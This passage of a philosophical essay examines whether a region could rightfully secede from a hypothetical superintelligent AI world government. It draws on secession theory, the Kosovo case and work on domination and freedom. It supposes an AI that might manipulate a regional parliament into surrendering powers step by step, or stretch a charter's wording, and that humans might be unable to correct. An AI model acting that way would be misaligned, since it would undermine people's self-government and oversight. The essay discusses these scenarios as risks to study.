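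Beran would let the region leave, because he counts only the consent of people alive now. Wellman would reach the same conclusion for a different reason. His point about leaving a childhood church applies to everyone in the region under thirty, because their parents' generation chose the AI. Buchanan, however, would let them leave only if the AI treated them unjustly.

But after thirty years, the region's departure would do more harm than an early refusal. Families would have spread across the border, and people elsewhere would have made plans that depended on the region. Catala's comparison with marital property suggests how to deal with some of this. In many places, spouses who divorce keep what each owned before the wedding and divide what they acquired together. By the same rule, the region would keep its land, and the two sides would divide the hospitals and power stations they had built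 since the founding vote.

### How an old claim might fade

Even a country with a good claim could lose it by waiting too long, though Buchanan's question about a "moral statute of limitations" has no agreed answer. The Baltic republics regained their independence in 1991, 51 years after the Soviet Union annexed them, when many people still remembered independence. It would be harder to justify undoing an annexation that nobody alive remembers.

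In the meantime, the people who suffered the wrong die. Others move in, and their children grow up there without having wronged anyone. The old parliament and courts disappear, until it isn't clear who would get the country back. Catala gives three or four generations as the time a group needs to acquire a claim, but that period could also suggest when an old claim weakens. After a century of governing itself through shared institutions, humanity might have become the kind of group that has a claim of its own.

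The authority might not gain a claim to the region if an AI made all the decisions and people had little political life to share. The region's old claim could also survive if its people kept their own institutions. Catala says a group stays the same group through what its members continue to do together. Someone can belong to two such groups at once, as Catalans cooperate both in Catalonia and in Spain. In that case she gives more weight to whichever represents the group's interests better. A region could therefore have a good claim for centuries if it kept an active parliament under the AI, but might lose that claim within a lifetime if the AI closed its parliament.

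Counting time during which the AI prevented the region's people from organising or refused to hear their case would reward it for closing parliaments. A fairer rule would exclude that time. The rule would also need a better unit than generations. If the AI's medicine let people live for 200 years, many of those who voted no would still be alive and objecting long after four generations had been born. Newcomers would have a right to stay in their homes, but the region could respect that right without keeping the AI.

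### From voting no to staying out

A regional vote against the authority is not a vote to secede. People who voted no wanted a world without the AI, and fewer of them might want independence if the AI still ruled everywhere else. Some yes voters might also change sides. Someone who voted yes because she wanted the whole world under one government might prefer to stay with her neighbours once a single government was no longer possible.

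The region would therefore need a second vote on whether to leave. This applies even to a country that the AI annexed, because the country has a right to regain its independence but nobody should force it to do so.

Countries that expected to vote no would be in a much better position if they knew beforehand that they could stay out. In a note with a similar aim, Forethought proposes reassuring countries outside an AGI project about their sovereignty, and tentatively suggests giving them major benefits from the technology as well. The reason is mostly practical. A country that expects a foreign project to become the world's government might steal the model's weights (the files that make up a trained AI), neglect safety in a rush to catch up, or launch a military strike. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

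A country that expected to lose a worldwide vote would have the same reason to attack the data centres the week before, though Forethought isn't discussing such a vote. A clause exempting countries that voted no would remove much of that reason. It would also partly answer Wellman's objection about consent, because each country's voters could choose to be exempt. If a country voted yes, the AI could more plausibly say that the country had agreed. If the AI later absorbed a country that had voted no, that would be hard to call anything but annexation.

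The promise would have to be credible, though, and once the AI could disarm every army, an exempt country could rely only on the AI's word. It would be safer to settle the exemption while countries still had some power to enforce it. The exemption also wouldn't help the province in the country of 100 million. Its country voted yes, so its 28 million opponents would be under the AI's rule.

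## Whether danger to everyone else cancels the right to leave

A region outside the world authority could still endanger the people living under it. If someone in the region released an engineered virus, it would spread across the border. Wellman's viability condition concerns whether the region could protect its own people. Danger to outsiders is a separate problem, because a majority's right to run its own affairs doesn't obviously include a right to risk everyone else's lives.

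### Croatia and Norway

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that existing theories mistakenly look for one right to secede that holds however dangerous the secession is. Norway left Sweden in 1905 without a war, but a genocidal ethnic conflict followed Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s. Few people who knew the area's history would have expected Croatia to leave peacefully. Serbs in Croatia remembered how Croats had massacred Serbs during the Second World War. Croatia declared independence without promising to protect its Serb minority, and Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia found that minority easy to mobilise.

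The entry concludes that choice theories suit safe secessions and remedial theories suit dangerous ones. Sweden would have been unreasonable to demand that the Norwegians prove it had abused them, and Canada would be unreasonable to demand the same of Quebec. But where leaving is likely to start a war, a group should have to show that it is escaping grave injustice, and the greater the danger, the graver the injustice must be. If a secession would probably set off a nuclear holocaust, even extreme injustice might not justify it.

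Philosophie.ch's *Elizabeth Levinson* page credits the 2021 version of this entry to Levinson and Allen Buchanan. If Buchanan also agrees with the current text, the best-known remedial theorist now thinks that remedial theories ask too much of groups that can leave safely.

A region's secession from the world authority would probably be peaceful, like Norway's from Sweden in 1905, because the AI could presumably stop supporters and opponents of secession from fighting. But if anyone with a modest laboratory can make a plague, one made in the seceded region could kill far more people than the Yugoslav wars did.

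It is awkward for this view that Norway's departure was safe partly because Sweden let it go. If Sweden had threatened to invade, the Norwegians would apparently have needed a grave injustice to justify leaving, although their own conduct would have been the same. A world authority would have even more control than Sweden had over how dangerous a departure is. The view therefore needs a rule that a ruler can't count dangers it creates or could easily remove as reasons against secession. Plenty of danger would still count, since the AI might be unable to prevent every plague.

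### A right that gives way and a right that was never there

A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks the window of an empty cabin and survives the night inside. Most people think she did nothing wrong but should pay for the window. The usual explanation is that her need overrode the owner's right without cancelling it. If she had sheltered in a public hut, she would owe nothing, because nobody had a right to keep her out.

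Danger to everyone else might override the region's right to secede, or it might prevent the right from arising. If it overrides the right, the AI denies the region something it has a claim to. The AI should then explain itself, perhaps apologise and pay compensation, and look for a less intrusive way of dealing with the danger. If the right never arises, it gives the AI no duty to do these things, though the AI might owe some of them for other reasons. In both cases the region could leave once the danger had passed, unless something else prevented it.

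The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the view that a group has no right to secede if it has suffered no serious injustice and its secession carries a high risk of massive violence. Other people may then interfere, and perhaps must, so they have no duty to stand aside, and a claim-right requires that duty.

This argument seems to prove too much. The cabin's owner had no claim that the hiker stay out and freeze, so by the same reasoning the owner had no right that night, and it becomes harder to say why the hiker should pay. In general, no right could be overridden, because each one would vanish as soon as somebody had a good enough reason to act against it. Some philosophers accept this and hold that every right has its exceptions built in, a view Wellman himself has defended.

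Whether compensation is owed depends only loosely on which view is correct. Schauer points out in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* that governments typically pay people whose land they take for a highway, but typically pay nothing to people whose speech they restrict because of a clear and present danger. Both groups have rightfully lost something they had a right to. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further and rejects the general principle that anyone who infringes a right must compensate its holder.

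The region might also deserve compensation without having had a right to leave. If 40 million people have to give up independence so that eight billion can be safer, it seems fair for those who benefit to compensate them. An apology is harder to justify this way. The AI could regret the region's bad luck, but it would owe an apology only if it had denied the region something it had a right to.

### Does Wellman count the wrong risks?

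The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wellman's viability condition treats secession as a matter only between the new state and the remaining one. Both governments might work well after the split and still go to war with each other, and the war might spread to neighbouring countries.

Wellman could answer that the right exists in such a case but the danger overrides it. The entry calls that arbitrary because "risk is risk". On its view, if a serious risk to people in the two states means that there is no right, an equally serious risk to their neighbours should mean the same, rather than only override the right.

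Wellman's best reply probably starts from his account of territory. A group that can't govern isn't qualified to take over the land, and a state that needs the land to function keeps its claim to it. The viability condition therefore helps settle whose land it is. Neighbours who fear a war may have an excellent reason to stop the secession, but they don't claim the land. Wellman's comparison with driving also helps here. Driving tests and road closures both prevent accidents, but someone who fails the test has no right to drive, whereas a qualified driver keeps her licence when the police close an icy road.

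This answers the charge that the distinction is arbitrary. It leaves open how great the danger has to be, which a theory of secession for dangerous times needs to address.

Under a world authority, everyone outside the region belongs to the remainder, but Wellman's viability condition might still not cover every risk to them. Suppose a virus from the region killed a billion of the remainder's 7.96 billion people. The AI could probably go on governing the survivors. Unless Wellman counted those deaths as a failure to protect basic rights, the remainder would stay viable and his condition would not block the secession. To block it, he would have to say that the danger overrides the right to secede, and how much danger it takes.

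### A small chance of a billion deaths

The answer can depend heavily on how much independence raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill one billion people. If independence would add a 0.1% chance of it over the new state's lifetime, the expected toll is one million deaths. If it would add only a 0.0001% chance, the expected toll is 1,000.

If the expected toll is a million, the region looks like Croatia, and on the risk-sensitive view it has no right to leave because it has suffered no grave injustice. If the expected toll is 1,000, each person on Earth faces an extra risk of about one in eight million, and the region looks much more like Norway. A strict remedial theorist would deny the region a right to leave in both cases because nobody has wronged it. A choice theorist would grant the right in both cases but say that the danger probably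 overrides it in the first.

How the AI treats the region also matters. If the AI were killing two million people there, it would be hard to justify telling the survivors to stay because of a 0.1% chance that leaving would cause a disaster.

Small changes in the assumptions can also change the verdict. If the 0.1% were a yearly risk, the chance of the catastrophe within a century would be about 9.5%, and the expected toll about 95 million. Keeping the region by force might also be dangerous. If it drove desperate opponents to sabotage and so added a 0.04% chance of the same catastrophe, independence would be only 0.06 percentage points riskier than refusal, a difference of 600,000 expected deaths.

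Expected deaths are probably not the right measure. A certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion have the same expected toll, yet few people would treat them alike. The chance of a billion deaths could be worse, because a disaster that size might destroy institutions that the survivors and their descendants need. It could also be easier to justify, because it spreads a tiny risk over everyone, whereas the certain loss might mean sacrificing 1,000 particular people.

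The measure also gives no weight to freedom. Letting people drive costs more than 1,000 lives, and so do many other things that a careful ruler could forbid. If an expected toll of 1,000 were enough to cancel the region's independence, it would be enough to cancel a great deal else. Expected deaths seem more useful for comparing two ways of handling the same danger than for fixing the point at which a right ends. (Nobody has ever observed a catastrophe of this kind, so the estimates would also be open to dispute, and the two sides would need to agree on who makes them.)

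The way people treat existing countries is a more sensible model. France has nuclear weapons, which add at least slightly to the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. People who worry about this ask France to limit or give up the weapons, but they don't conclude that it has no right to be an independent country.

The AI could treat the region the same way. Suppose nearly all the added danger comes from research on deadly viruses, and a ban with inspections would remove 99.9% of the danger. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and the expected deaths from a million to 1,000. The million expected deaths would be a very good argument for the ban, but once it was in place, only the remaining 1,000 would count against independence.

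If the region rejected the ban, its right to leave would be much easier to override, because it would be demanding the freedom to endanger everyone else as well as independence. The approach would also fail if anyone with an ordinary computer could cause the catastrophe, because preventing it might require watching everybody all the time.

### Weltman's theory that secession must make the world more just

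The risk-sensitive view gives some weight to people's wish to govern themselves, but the philosopher Daniel Weltman, in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, gives that wish no weight in itself. He holds that a group has a right to secede only if its leaving would make the world more just, and that otherwise the right "evaporates". He means cosmopolitan justice, on which every human being counts equally and people don't owe more to someone merely because they share a country.

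In his dissertation, *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, Weltman (2018) breaks the right to secede into powers to impose duties on others. They must not interfere with the founding of the new state, must treat it as they are obliged to treat any other, and must not annex it. A group gets these powers only when its departure would be an improvement. Weltman admits that this is barely a right in the usual sense, since rights normally let people do some things that aren't for the best.

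Two of Weltman's examples show how little weight he gives the group's wishes. In one, secessionists want to spend their wealth on a fancy opera house, while the state they want to leave would tax them to save five million foreigners from starvation. Weltman says they may not secede. In the other, the Montagues and Capulets share a state and can't stand each other. A split would make both more productive, fairer to their own poor and more generous to needy people abroad, but neither family wants to secede. Weltman thinks they would still have a right to secede, and perhaps a duty to do so.

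Weltman writes about states, though he adds in a note that his approach could work for other arrangements of political authority. If the world ruler were perfectly just, his approach would give the region no right to leave, because nobody can improve on perfect justice. The region would have to stay even if its departure added no risk.

The result could change if justice requires that people be able to vote their rulers out, because an AI that nobody can remove would then be less than perfectly just, however well it governed. Weltman's test compares secession with the present situation, so a region that planned to hold elections might pass it if the gain outweighed any added danger and the losses to the AI's supporters there.

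Weltman's main argument against a stronger right is that anyone who stops the opera house puts justice above self-determination, and he sees no reason to do that in one case but not in every case. But one value can outweigh another in some cases without doing so in all of them. A doctor may break confidentiality to prevent a murder, but that doesn't mean she may break it whenever doing so would make the world slightly better. Similarly, saving five million people can outweigh a group's independence even if a small improvement in the tax system can't.

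The more familiar objection is that the theory permits colonialism. Weltman accepts that he can't call a takeover wrong in itself if the foreign power would govern the country more justly than its own people do. In *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* (2024), he argues that colonialism was wrong because of its massacres, famines, exploitation and racism, and that no real colonial project has ever satisfied any cosmopolitan theory of justice. He also describes an imaginary case that he finds much less objectionable. A famine drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado to grow food, and they set up a peaceful democracy there that respects everyone's rights. Weltman doubts that the Coloradans would have the kind of complaint that the subjects of real empires had.

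Margaret Moore objects that this can't explain the deep conviction that colonial rule always wrongs the people under it. Weltman relies on a reply by Laura Valentini. If colonialism is wrong because it overrides the wills of individuals, then every government needs the consent of every citizen, which hardly anyone believes. If it is wrong because it overrides the will of a group, then groups matter in their own right, and a tyranny could complain when outsiders rescue its victims against its will.

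Beran would accept the first half of the dilemma, since he thinks governments need consent. Wellman can also answer the dilemma, by saying that a group's claim to govern itself comes from its members and lasts only while the group protects their basic rights. On that view, a decent country would have such a claim and a tyranny wouldn't.

Weltman's defence is strongest as a point about history. It condemns every past empire, because all of them were cruel. He concedes that a just AI would be an exception. He would not object if it annexed a well-run country and governed it slightly better, so his theory protects people only from bad foreign rulers. Anyone who thinks the Austrians in Wellman's example would have a valid complaint against a superior Swiss government has a reason to reject Weltman's theory.

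### The next region to ask

Even a safe departure might encourage unsafe ones. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, James Fearon (2004) argues that outside powers can't judge partitions case by case, because granting one changes other groups' incentives. He was writing about proposals to end ethnic wars by dividing countries. If powerful states step in once the fighting gets bad enough, they give groups a reason to make it worse.

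Fearon gives the deliberately far-fetched example of Staten Island, where 60% of voters once backed independence from New York. If militants there started assassinating officials and got a seat at the UN for it, opportunists all over the world would try the same. He thinks something similar happened in Kosovo. The Dayton agreement on Bosnia seemed to reward the violent leaders of the Bosnian Serbs with virtual independence. Kosovo's Albanians had been debating whether to stick to peaceful resistance, and one faction then began a guerrilla campaign. The faction deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and NATO intervened on its side in 1999.

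The partition advocate Chaim Kaufmann thinks attempting secession usually harms a group so much that only groups with no alternative try it. Fearon replies that small factions often start secessionist wars while the wider public suffers the consequences. He adds that many groups might respond to encouragement to secede. Of the 708 ethnic minorities on his list, at least 100 had members who took part in significant rebellion between 1945 and 1998.

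Fearon objects mainly to partitions imposed by force, and much less to ones that both sides accept. Still, the AI would have to consider which other regions might follow the first. If 30 more regions left and each added a 0.0001% chance of the catastrophe, the expected toll would rise from 1,000 to 31,000. Refusing the first region for this reason would penalize it for choices that others haven't made yet. But if the AI let 20 regions go and then stopped, the next could fairly complain that it was no more dangerous than the first.

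Fearon's argument seems more useful for deciding what the AI should reward. Releasing whichever regions caused the most trouble would encourage regions to cause trouble, while releasing those that voted peacefully and accepted limits on dangerous technology would give regions a reason to do both. Fearon suggests tying outside support for partition to whether a state respects human and minority rights, which would give governments a reason to treat minorities decently. He admits that rebels could still try to provoke abuses, and that it is hard to imagine states letting a court break them up. He says a court that could decide who gets a state and enforce its decision would end the system of states. A world authority would already have ended that system, so the lack of an enforcer would no longer be the obstacle.

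The risk-sensitive view gives groups that want to leave a reason to make themselves safe, which is good. But it also gives their rulers a reason to make leaving look dangerous, and a superintelligent ruler could be very convincing.

### Force

Even if the danger were great enough to cancel the region's right to leave, the AI would still face moral limits on how it could stop the region from leaving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream just war theory permits force only to remedy very serious injustices or to exercise very important rights, and only if the harm is proportionate.

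These limits apply to secessionists too, and they pose a problem for choice theories. On Wellman's view, a majority may have a right to its own state simply because it prefers one, but that preference doesn't seem to be a just cause for war. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of an essay collection on the ethics of secession, compares several secessionist movements using the traditional tests for going to war, which include just cause, proportionality, last resort and likelihood of success. A region fighting a superintelligent world authority would fail the test of likely success.

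The AI would always pass that test, so only the other tests could restrain it. Suppose that occupying the region would kill 20,000 people. That would be far out of proportion if it prevented 1,000 expected deaths. It might be proportionate if the expected toll were a million, but force would still have to be a last resort, so the AI would first have to offer independence with inspections. Any force would also have to be limited to the source of the danger. If the danger came from three laboratories, the AI would have grounds for closing them but not for occupying the whole region. And if the region declared independence, stopped paying taxes and endangered nobody, the AI would have trouble naming any just cause for violence, whether or not the region had a right to secede.

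A superintelligence might be able to disarm and occupy the region without killing anyone. The occupation would still do serious harm, because 28 million people would live under a threat of force for as long as they objected, possibly for the rest of their lives. Any judgment of whether the occupation is proportionate has to count that harm as well as deaths.

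## Whether self-government inside the order would be enough

The AI could offer the region a compromise in which elected human officials run its schools, courts, police and taxes, while the AI keeps final authority over the whole planet. Remedial theorists propose much the same arrangement for groups that have suffered no injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that remedial theories miss what most separatist movements care about, because these movements want to govern their own nation and aren't mainly protesting against injustice. The usual reply is that a strict rule on secession leaves room for generous self-government, but this works only if remedial theorists can also say when autonomy is enough.

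Whether self-government would be enough for the region depends on what the 28 million opponents object to and whether they could trust the AI to honor the agreement.

### People who can never win

Members of a permanent minority lose a vote and can't expect to win the next one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who want religious law in a state that firmly separates church and state. They may respect everyone's rights and obey every law, but any government they help elect will still be secular.

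People who think no machine should have final authority over them would be a permanent minority if the founding vote was the last one. If the AI submitted to a new vote every ten years, they would need just over 800 million of its 4.8 billion supporters, or about one in six, to change their minds. That is a big swing but not an impossible one, so they wouldn't necessarily stay in the minority.

Being a permanent minority doesn't by itself entitle a group to a state. According to the encyclopedia, the group would still have to show why it needs independence rather than autonomy, and why it should have the land it lives on. After the Second World War, for example, some people proposed a Jewish homeland in part of Germany. The group's commitment must also be compatible with other people's basic rights. The slaveholding South's commitment did not meet this condition, but wanting human rulers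 easily does.

How much autonomy would help depends on how the opponents would put their objection. A woman who doesn't want a machine to decide her divorce or her children's syllabus could get nearly everything she wants, because human judges and teachers would decide. If she thinks no machine should have final authority over her, she would get everything except what she asked for. The AI could still overrule the judge, even if it never did. A linguistic minority that gains control of its schools may be satisfied, but a republican whose king lets the town council run the town still has a king. (Someone who thinks no machine should have final authority over anybody wouldn't be satisfied by secession either, because the AI would go on ruling the other 99.5% of humanity.)

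### Why Stilz usually stops at autonomy

Stilz argues that people want to be "makers" of their political institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. She imagines that France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as a Parisian. She then supposes that a referendum across both countries had approved the annexation beforehand, with a majority made up almost entirely of French voters. Everyone had a vote, but Stilz still finds the annexation objectionable because Libya had no separate say. The world authority's founding vote looks a lot like that referendum, especially if the region used to be a country.

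Stilz argues that a state must protect basic rights and that most of the people it rules must also affirm their part in keeping it going. She compares this to working at a university. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean appointed the candidate she preferred. Likewise, people in the region could object if the AI overruled their parliament, even if they agreed with the AI.

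Part of this argument changes when the ruler is a superintelligence. Stilz says that ordinary people make a state work by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with the police, which is why they can regard it as their own creation. An AI might need very little of that help. If it could keep order alone, even its supporters would live under its rule without helping to sustain it.

*Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (Morales-Gálvez, 2021) is an interview with Stilz about when a minority has a claim to govern itself. She says the group must have been unable to affirm its place in the state for a significant period. It must also have representative institutions on its territory that its members support more willingly than the state's, and be able to build at least minimally just government on them. The state then has a weighty reason to grant the group self-government, though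 a weightier concern, such as a likely civil war, could temporarily override it.

The region couldn't meet the first condition on the day the AI took office, because its people wouldn't have had time to become persistently alienated, though they might after twenty years. An old province with its own parliament would clearly have the right institutions. Districts with nothing in common except their votes would have to build some, though Stilz accepts that a broadly representative separatist party can be enough.

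In *Justifying self-determination*, Shorten (2026) also bases claims to self-government on persistent alienation, but doesn't think feeling alienated is enough. The group's political position has to injure its members' standing as citizens. The AI's opponents would find this hard to show if the AI treated them exactly as it treated its supporters. They could argue that rule by a machine injures everyone's standing, but then the supporters would be alienated too, without noticing it.

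*Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) makes a different criticism of Stilz, arguing that she gives people's unwillingness to share a government a lot of weight when a group wants to secede but hardly any when citizens want to keep migrants out. This criticism matters less for the region than for most separatists, because the AI's opponents there object mainly to the ruler rather than to the people they would share a government with.

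Stilz accepts secession even where there has been no injustice in what she calls "near-ideal" cases, where nearly everyone in the territory wants to leave, there is no real prospect of war, and both states will work well afterwards. The region fails the first condition because it would still have 10.5 million supporters of the AI even if the district went back. When a population is divided like this, Stilz thinks federalism is usually fairer. People who identify with the larger state remain under it in some matters, and the alienated minority makes its own decisions in others.

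She also gives more weight to alienation that comes from past mistreatment. A woman whose husband has stopped drinking may still be unable to go on with the marriage, and Stilz thinks Algeria and Ireland were in a similar position even after their rulers had improved. Scotland and Quebec have no recent history of such mistreatment, so she thinks it may be reasonable to make leaving more expensive for them or to offer them something short of independence. The region is more like Scotland, unless the AI annexed it.

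Autonomy within the order is a sensible compromise when the two sides disagree about things that can be shared out, such as schools and taxes. Final authority is harder to share. If that is what the opponents care about, autonomy gives the 12 million supporters what they want on the main point and gives the 28 million opponents nothing. Independence would do the reverse and disappoint fewer people. Stilz's argument for federalism would still be a good one to anyone mainly worried about matters like schooling, but it is weaker here than in Scotland.

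### How Kosovo lost its autonomy

Stilz doesn't think states should be free to withdraw autonomy at will, and she wants other countries to penalise states that persistently refuse to grant it. Under a world authority there would be no other countries to do that, so the region would have to rely on whatever protection the AI had agreed to. Kosovo's history shows that such protection can fail.

Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution made Kosovo a province of Serbia but gave it broad powers. Kosovo could write its own constitution, had its own constitutional court, and sent a representative to Yugoslavia's collective presidency. Serbia also needed the consent of Kosovo's assembly to amend the Serbian constitution so, at least on paper, nobody could take Kosovo's powers away unless Kosovo agreed.

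Kosovo's assembly agreed to Serbia's constitutional amendments on 23 March 1989. Two witnesses told the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY 2009) that police and military vehicles surrounded the assembly building during the session, though one of them hadn't been there. Ibrahim Rugova, who led the main Kosovo Albanian party, testified that members came under pressure and that the ten who voted no later suffered reprisals. Serbia adopted the amendments five days later. They gave Serbia control over Kosovo's policing, education and taxes, and ended Kosovo's veto over further amendments.

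Serbia then found it easier to remove the rest of Kosovo's self-government. On 2 July 1990, members of Kosovo's assembly were shut out of their building and declared Kosovo a republic. Serbia suspended the assembly three days later and went on to effectively abolish Kosovo's constitutional court.

*Kosovo under Milošević, 1990-1999* describes Milošević's regime as acting unilaterally and by unconstitutional means. But in 1989 every assembly whose approval Serbia needed voted for the constitutional amendments. The tribunal's judges had no doubt that the amendments took away substantial autonomy, but a constitutional expert testifying for the defence could still call them a "redistribution of competencies" that left Kosovo's autonomous status unchanged.

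A veto protects a region only while its representatives can safely say no. The AI wouldn't need force to get their consent. It might persuade the region's parliament that one small transfer of power would save thousands of lives, and then make an equally good case for the next one. If each argument was honest, it would be hard to say that the AI had done anything wrong. But people in the region might be unable to tell an honest argument from a manipulative one.

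Kosovo's Albanians could also resist. They taught children in private homes and funded an unofficial government with a voluntary tax and money from emigrants. A decade after the vote, NATO intervened. A region under the world authority would have no foreign allies, and it could run secret schools only if the AI chose not to look for them.

### A promise with nobody to enforce it

Rost makes a similar point about superintelligent authorities in general. A central bank can be independent without becoming tyrannical partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. A formal power to overrule a superintelligence isn't enough if people can't use it in practice. A charter of autonomy that nobody can enforce against the AI has the same weakness.

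People sometimes keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. Unlike Milošević, an AI might not want more power. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would try to expand its powers as large human bureaucracies tend to. If the AI's builders had succeeded in making it keep its commitments, the region's autonomy could be safer than under any human government, because no election or change of leader would lead the AI to break its word.

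It would be difficult to know whether the builders had made an AI committed to keeping its promises, since one that kept them only for convenience would behave the same way until it stopped. The charter's wording would also matter. Suppose the charter let the region run its own laboratories and schools "except where public safety requires otherwise". If the AI decided what safety required, it could follow that wording exactly and still leave the region with very little control over either. It might do this in good faith, because a superintelligence would notice dangers that nobody else could see.

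The region's autonomy would also depend on who could change the AI. If voters in the rest of the world could instruct it to cancel the charter, the autonomy would last only as long as a majority that had already outvoted the region chose to keep it. If nobody could change the AI's commitments, the region would be safe from that majority, but nobody could correct mistakes in the drafting. The best arrangement is probably to let the charter change only with the region's agreement. Kosovo had this protection and still lost its autonomy under pressure, so it would be worth having only if the AI could be trusted not to put improper pressure on the region.

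If the AI reliably kept its word, autonomy would be much more attractive. Independence would be more attractive too, because the AI could promise to respect a region's border as easily as its charter of self-government.

### Independence by permission

Bostrom says that a world government wouldn't count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. By the same reasoning, a region independent enough to threaten the AI's supremacy would end the singleton. So a singleton would only let a region go if it could take the region back at any time.

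The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom fits this situation well. He thinks being free means having no master, not just being left alone. A slave whose owner never gives an order is still a slave, because the owner could start giving orders tomorrow. To be free, people need what Pettit calls "antipower", which *Digital Domination* (2025) explains as reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern their lives.

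Rost applies this test to a superintelligent authority and finds that the authority would dominate people simply because it is so much more capable than they are. Republicans such as Pettit normally address domination by reforming the institution responsible, for instance by replacing its officials or limiting its mandate. Such reforms don't help when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) compares life under a benevolent superintelligence to being the pet of a kind owner. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) responds that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

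Sparrow's objection seems to apply equally to a region that secedes. If the AI could end the region's independence in an afternoon, the region's people would have a master on Pettit's account whether they accepted autonomy or seceded.

Luxembourg couldn't defeat France either, but it is still independent. It has allies and treaties, though, and French voters would probably object to an invasion. The region would have only the voters who stayed in the order to protect it, and only if they could still control the AI. If they could, leaving would have a disadvantage that separatists don't usually face, because the region's people would give up their own votes over the AI, which are one in every 200, while remaining within its reach. If nobody could control the AI, they would have no real votes to lose. So, oddly, a follower of Pettit has more reason to stay under an AI that voters can dismiss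 than under one they can't.

Stilz disagrees with Pettit about how much democratic control can achieve. She told Morales-Gálvez that even a state fully controlled by its voters can impose alien views on a minority that doesn't feel part of the electorate. On her account, the region could gain something from leaving even if it survived only because the AI held back. Its people would make their own laws and have their own highest court, and they could see the result as their own work.

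Independence would also change what the AI was entitled to do. Under autonomy, the AI would have the final authority to strike down the region's laws, but after secession, striking one down would be an attack on another country. An AI that didn't care about its duties could ignore this difference, and independence would then be worth little more than autonomy. An AI built to take its duties seriously would treat an independent region very differently from an autonomous one, so the region would gain most from independence under the kind of AI it had least reason to fear.

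### Moving instead of seceding

Moving abroad is usually easier for a family than changing a border, but a world authority would leave the AI's opponents nowhere outside its rule to go. Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, makes this a central objection to any world government. Somin, a law professor who favours mostly open borders, thinks "foot voting" is in important ways better than voting in elections. A single ballot almost never changes who governs, whereas someone who moves to another country gets a different government. People who move also have more reason than voters to learn about their options first.

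Competition between countries protects those who stay at home too. Somin thinks the example of the West played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. A world dictatorship would have no freer neighbour to set an example or to overthrow it. He also worries that a democratic world government could become a dictatorship over time. If the chance of this were 1% each year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Somin gives the figure as 37%, which is actually the chance that the democracy would survive, so the correct figure strengthens his argument.

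Somin was writing about human governments, and the yearly risk for an AI could be far lower or far higher. But his argument gives a reason to let the region go that doesn't depend on the region's rights. One independent region would give everybody else a place to move to and something to compare the AI with. It would soon fill up, because if 1% of the AI's opponents elsewhere moved in, they would add about 32 million people to a population of 40 million. The comparison could still be useful to all eight billion people, provided they could get honest news of how the region was doing.

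Somin admits that a world government might increase foot voting by removing barriers between countries. But he isn't confident that it would, since many governments restrict movement within their own borders, and he doubts that a federal constitution would keep its regions distinct. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central governments have become much more powerful over time, often because a crisis seemed to require it. An AI with no party to help and no election to win would avoid some of the causes of centralization, but it would still face crises.

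If the AI opened the borders, the result could resemble the framework that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Because people disagree about the best way to live, Nozick imagined many communities, each run in its own way, with people free to choose among them. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, quotes Nozick's line that "utopia will consist of utopias" and argues that something like this framework is now close to a consensus among people who write about good futures with advanced AI.

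The framework would help people whom secession can't help. Someone who opposes the AI but whose neighbours nearly all voted yes could move to a community with human judges and human teachers. A supporter in the region could move the other way. Neither move would require a majority to change anyone else's government.

But moving is hard for reasons other than money. Stilz thinks that people have a right to stay where they live because their work, friendships and plans depend on the place. A sixty-year-old farmer who has to leave her valley to live under human judges suffers a loss that the AI's supporter on the next farm doesn't. New communities also need land, and Ramsahoye points out that existing states own the vast majority of it. And all these communities would still be under the AI, so the framework would suit the woman worried about the syllabus better than the one who rejects a machine's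 final authority.

Ramsahoye's main concern is that Nozick's framework might not last, because it needs communities to keep their own cultures while leaving their borders open to people and ideas. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one way of life can spread until every community is the same. If cultures are strong but borders close, each community becomes an enclave that nobody can leave. If borders close and cultures also decay, everything stagnates.

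A human-run community inside the AI's order could easily lose its members or end up trapping them. Its young people would hear about the AI's hospitals and perhaps about jobs they could do with its help. If 2% of the population left each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about 35 years. The elders might respond by blocking the AI's services, then news about them, and finally the road out. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the "symmetry problem", because the defences that stop one culture from taking over can also trap a community's own members. He thinks it is an open question whether communities can keep out hostile influence without keeping out everything else.

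The article illustrates its four possible outcomes with historical examples but gives no evidence of how likely each one is. It also leaves its preferred middle course largely unspecified. Still, the danger of closed communities is familiar from existing sects and dictatorships. Ramsahoye wants a world federation to guarantee that people can leave, if necessary by intervening nonviolently against communities that lock their members in. In the invented example, the AI would have to intervene. A community founded to escape the AI's authority would need to accept that much of it, or its children might be unable to leave.

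## Votes, terms and judges for a lawful departure

If the terms of the founding vote include a way to leave, the region can leave without proving a unilateral right to secede. Even Buchanan, whose theory would otherwise give the region no right to leave, does not object to a departure that the constitution allows. For people whose ruler treats them well, the wording of the constitution may matter more than which theory of secession is correct.

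### Should there be a way out at all?

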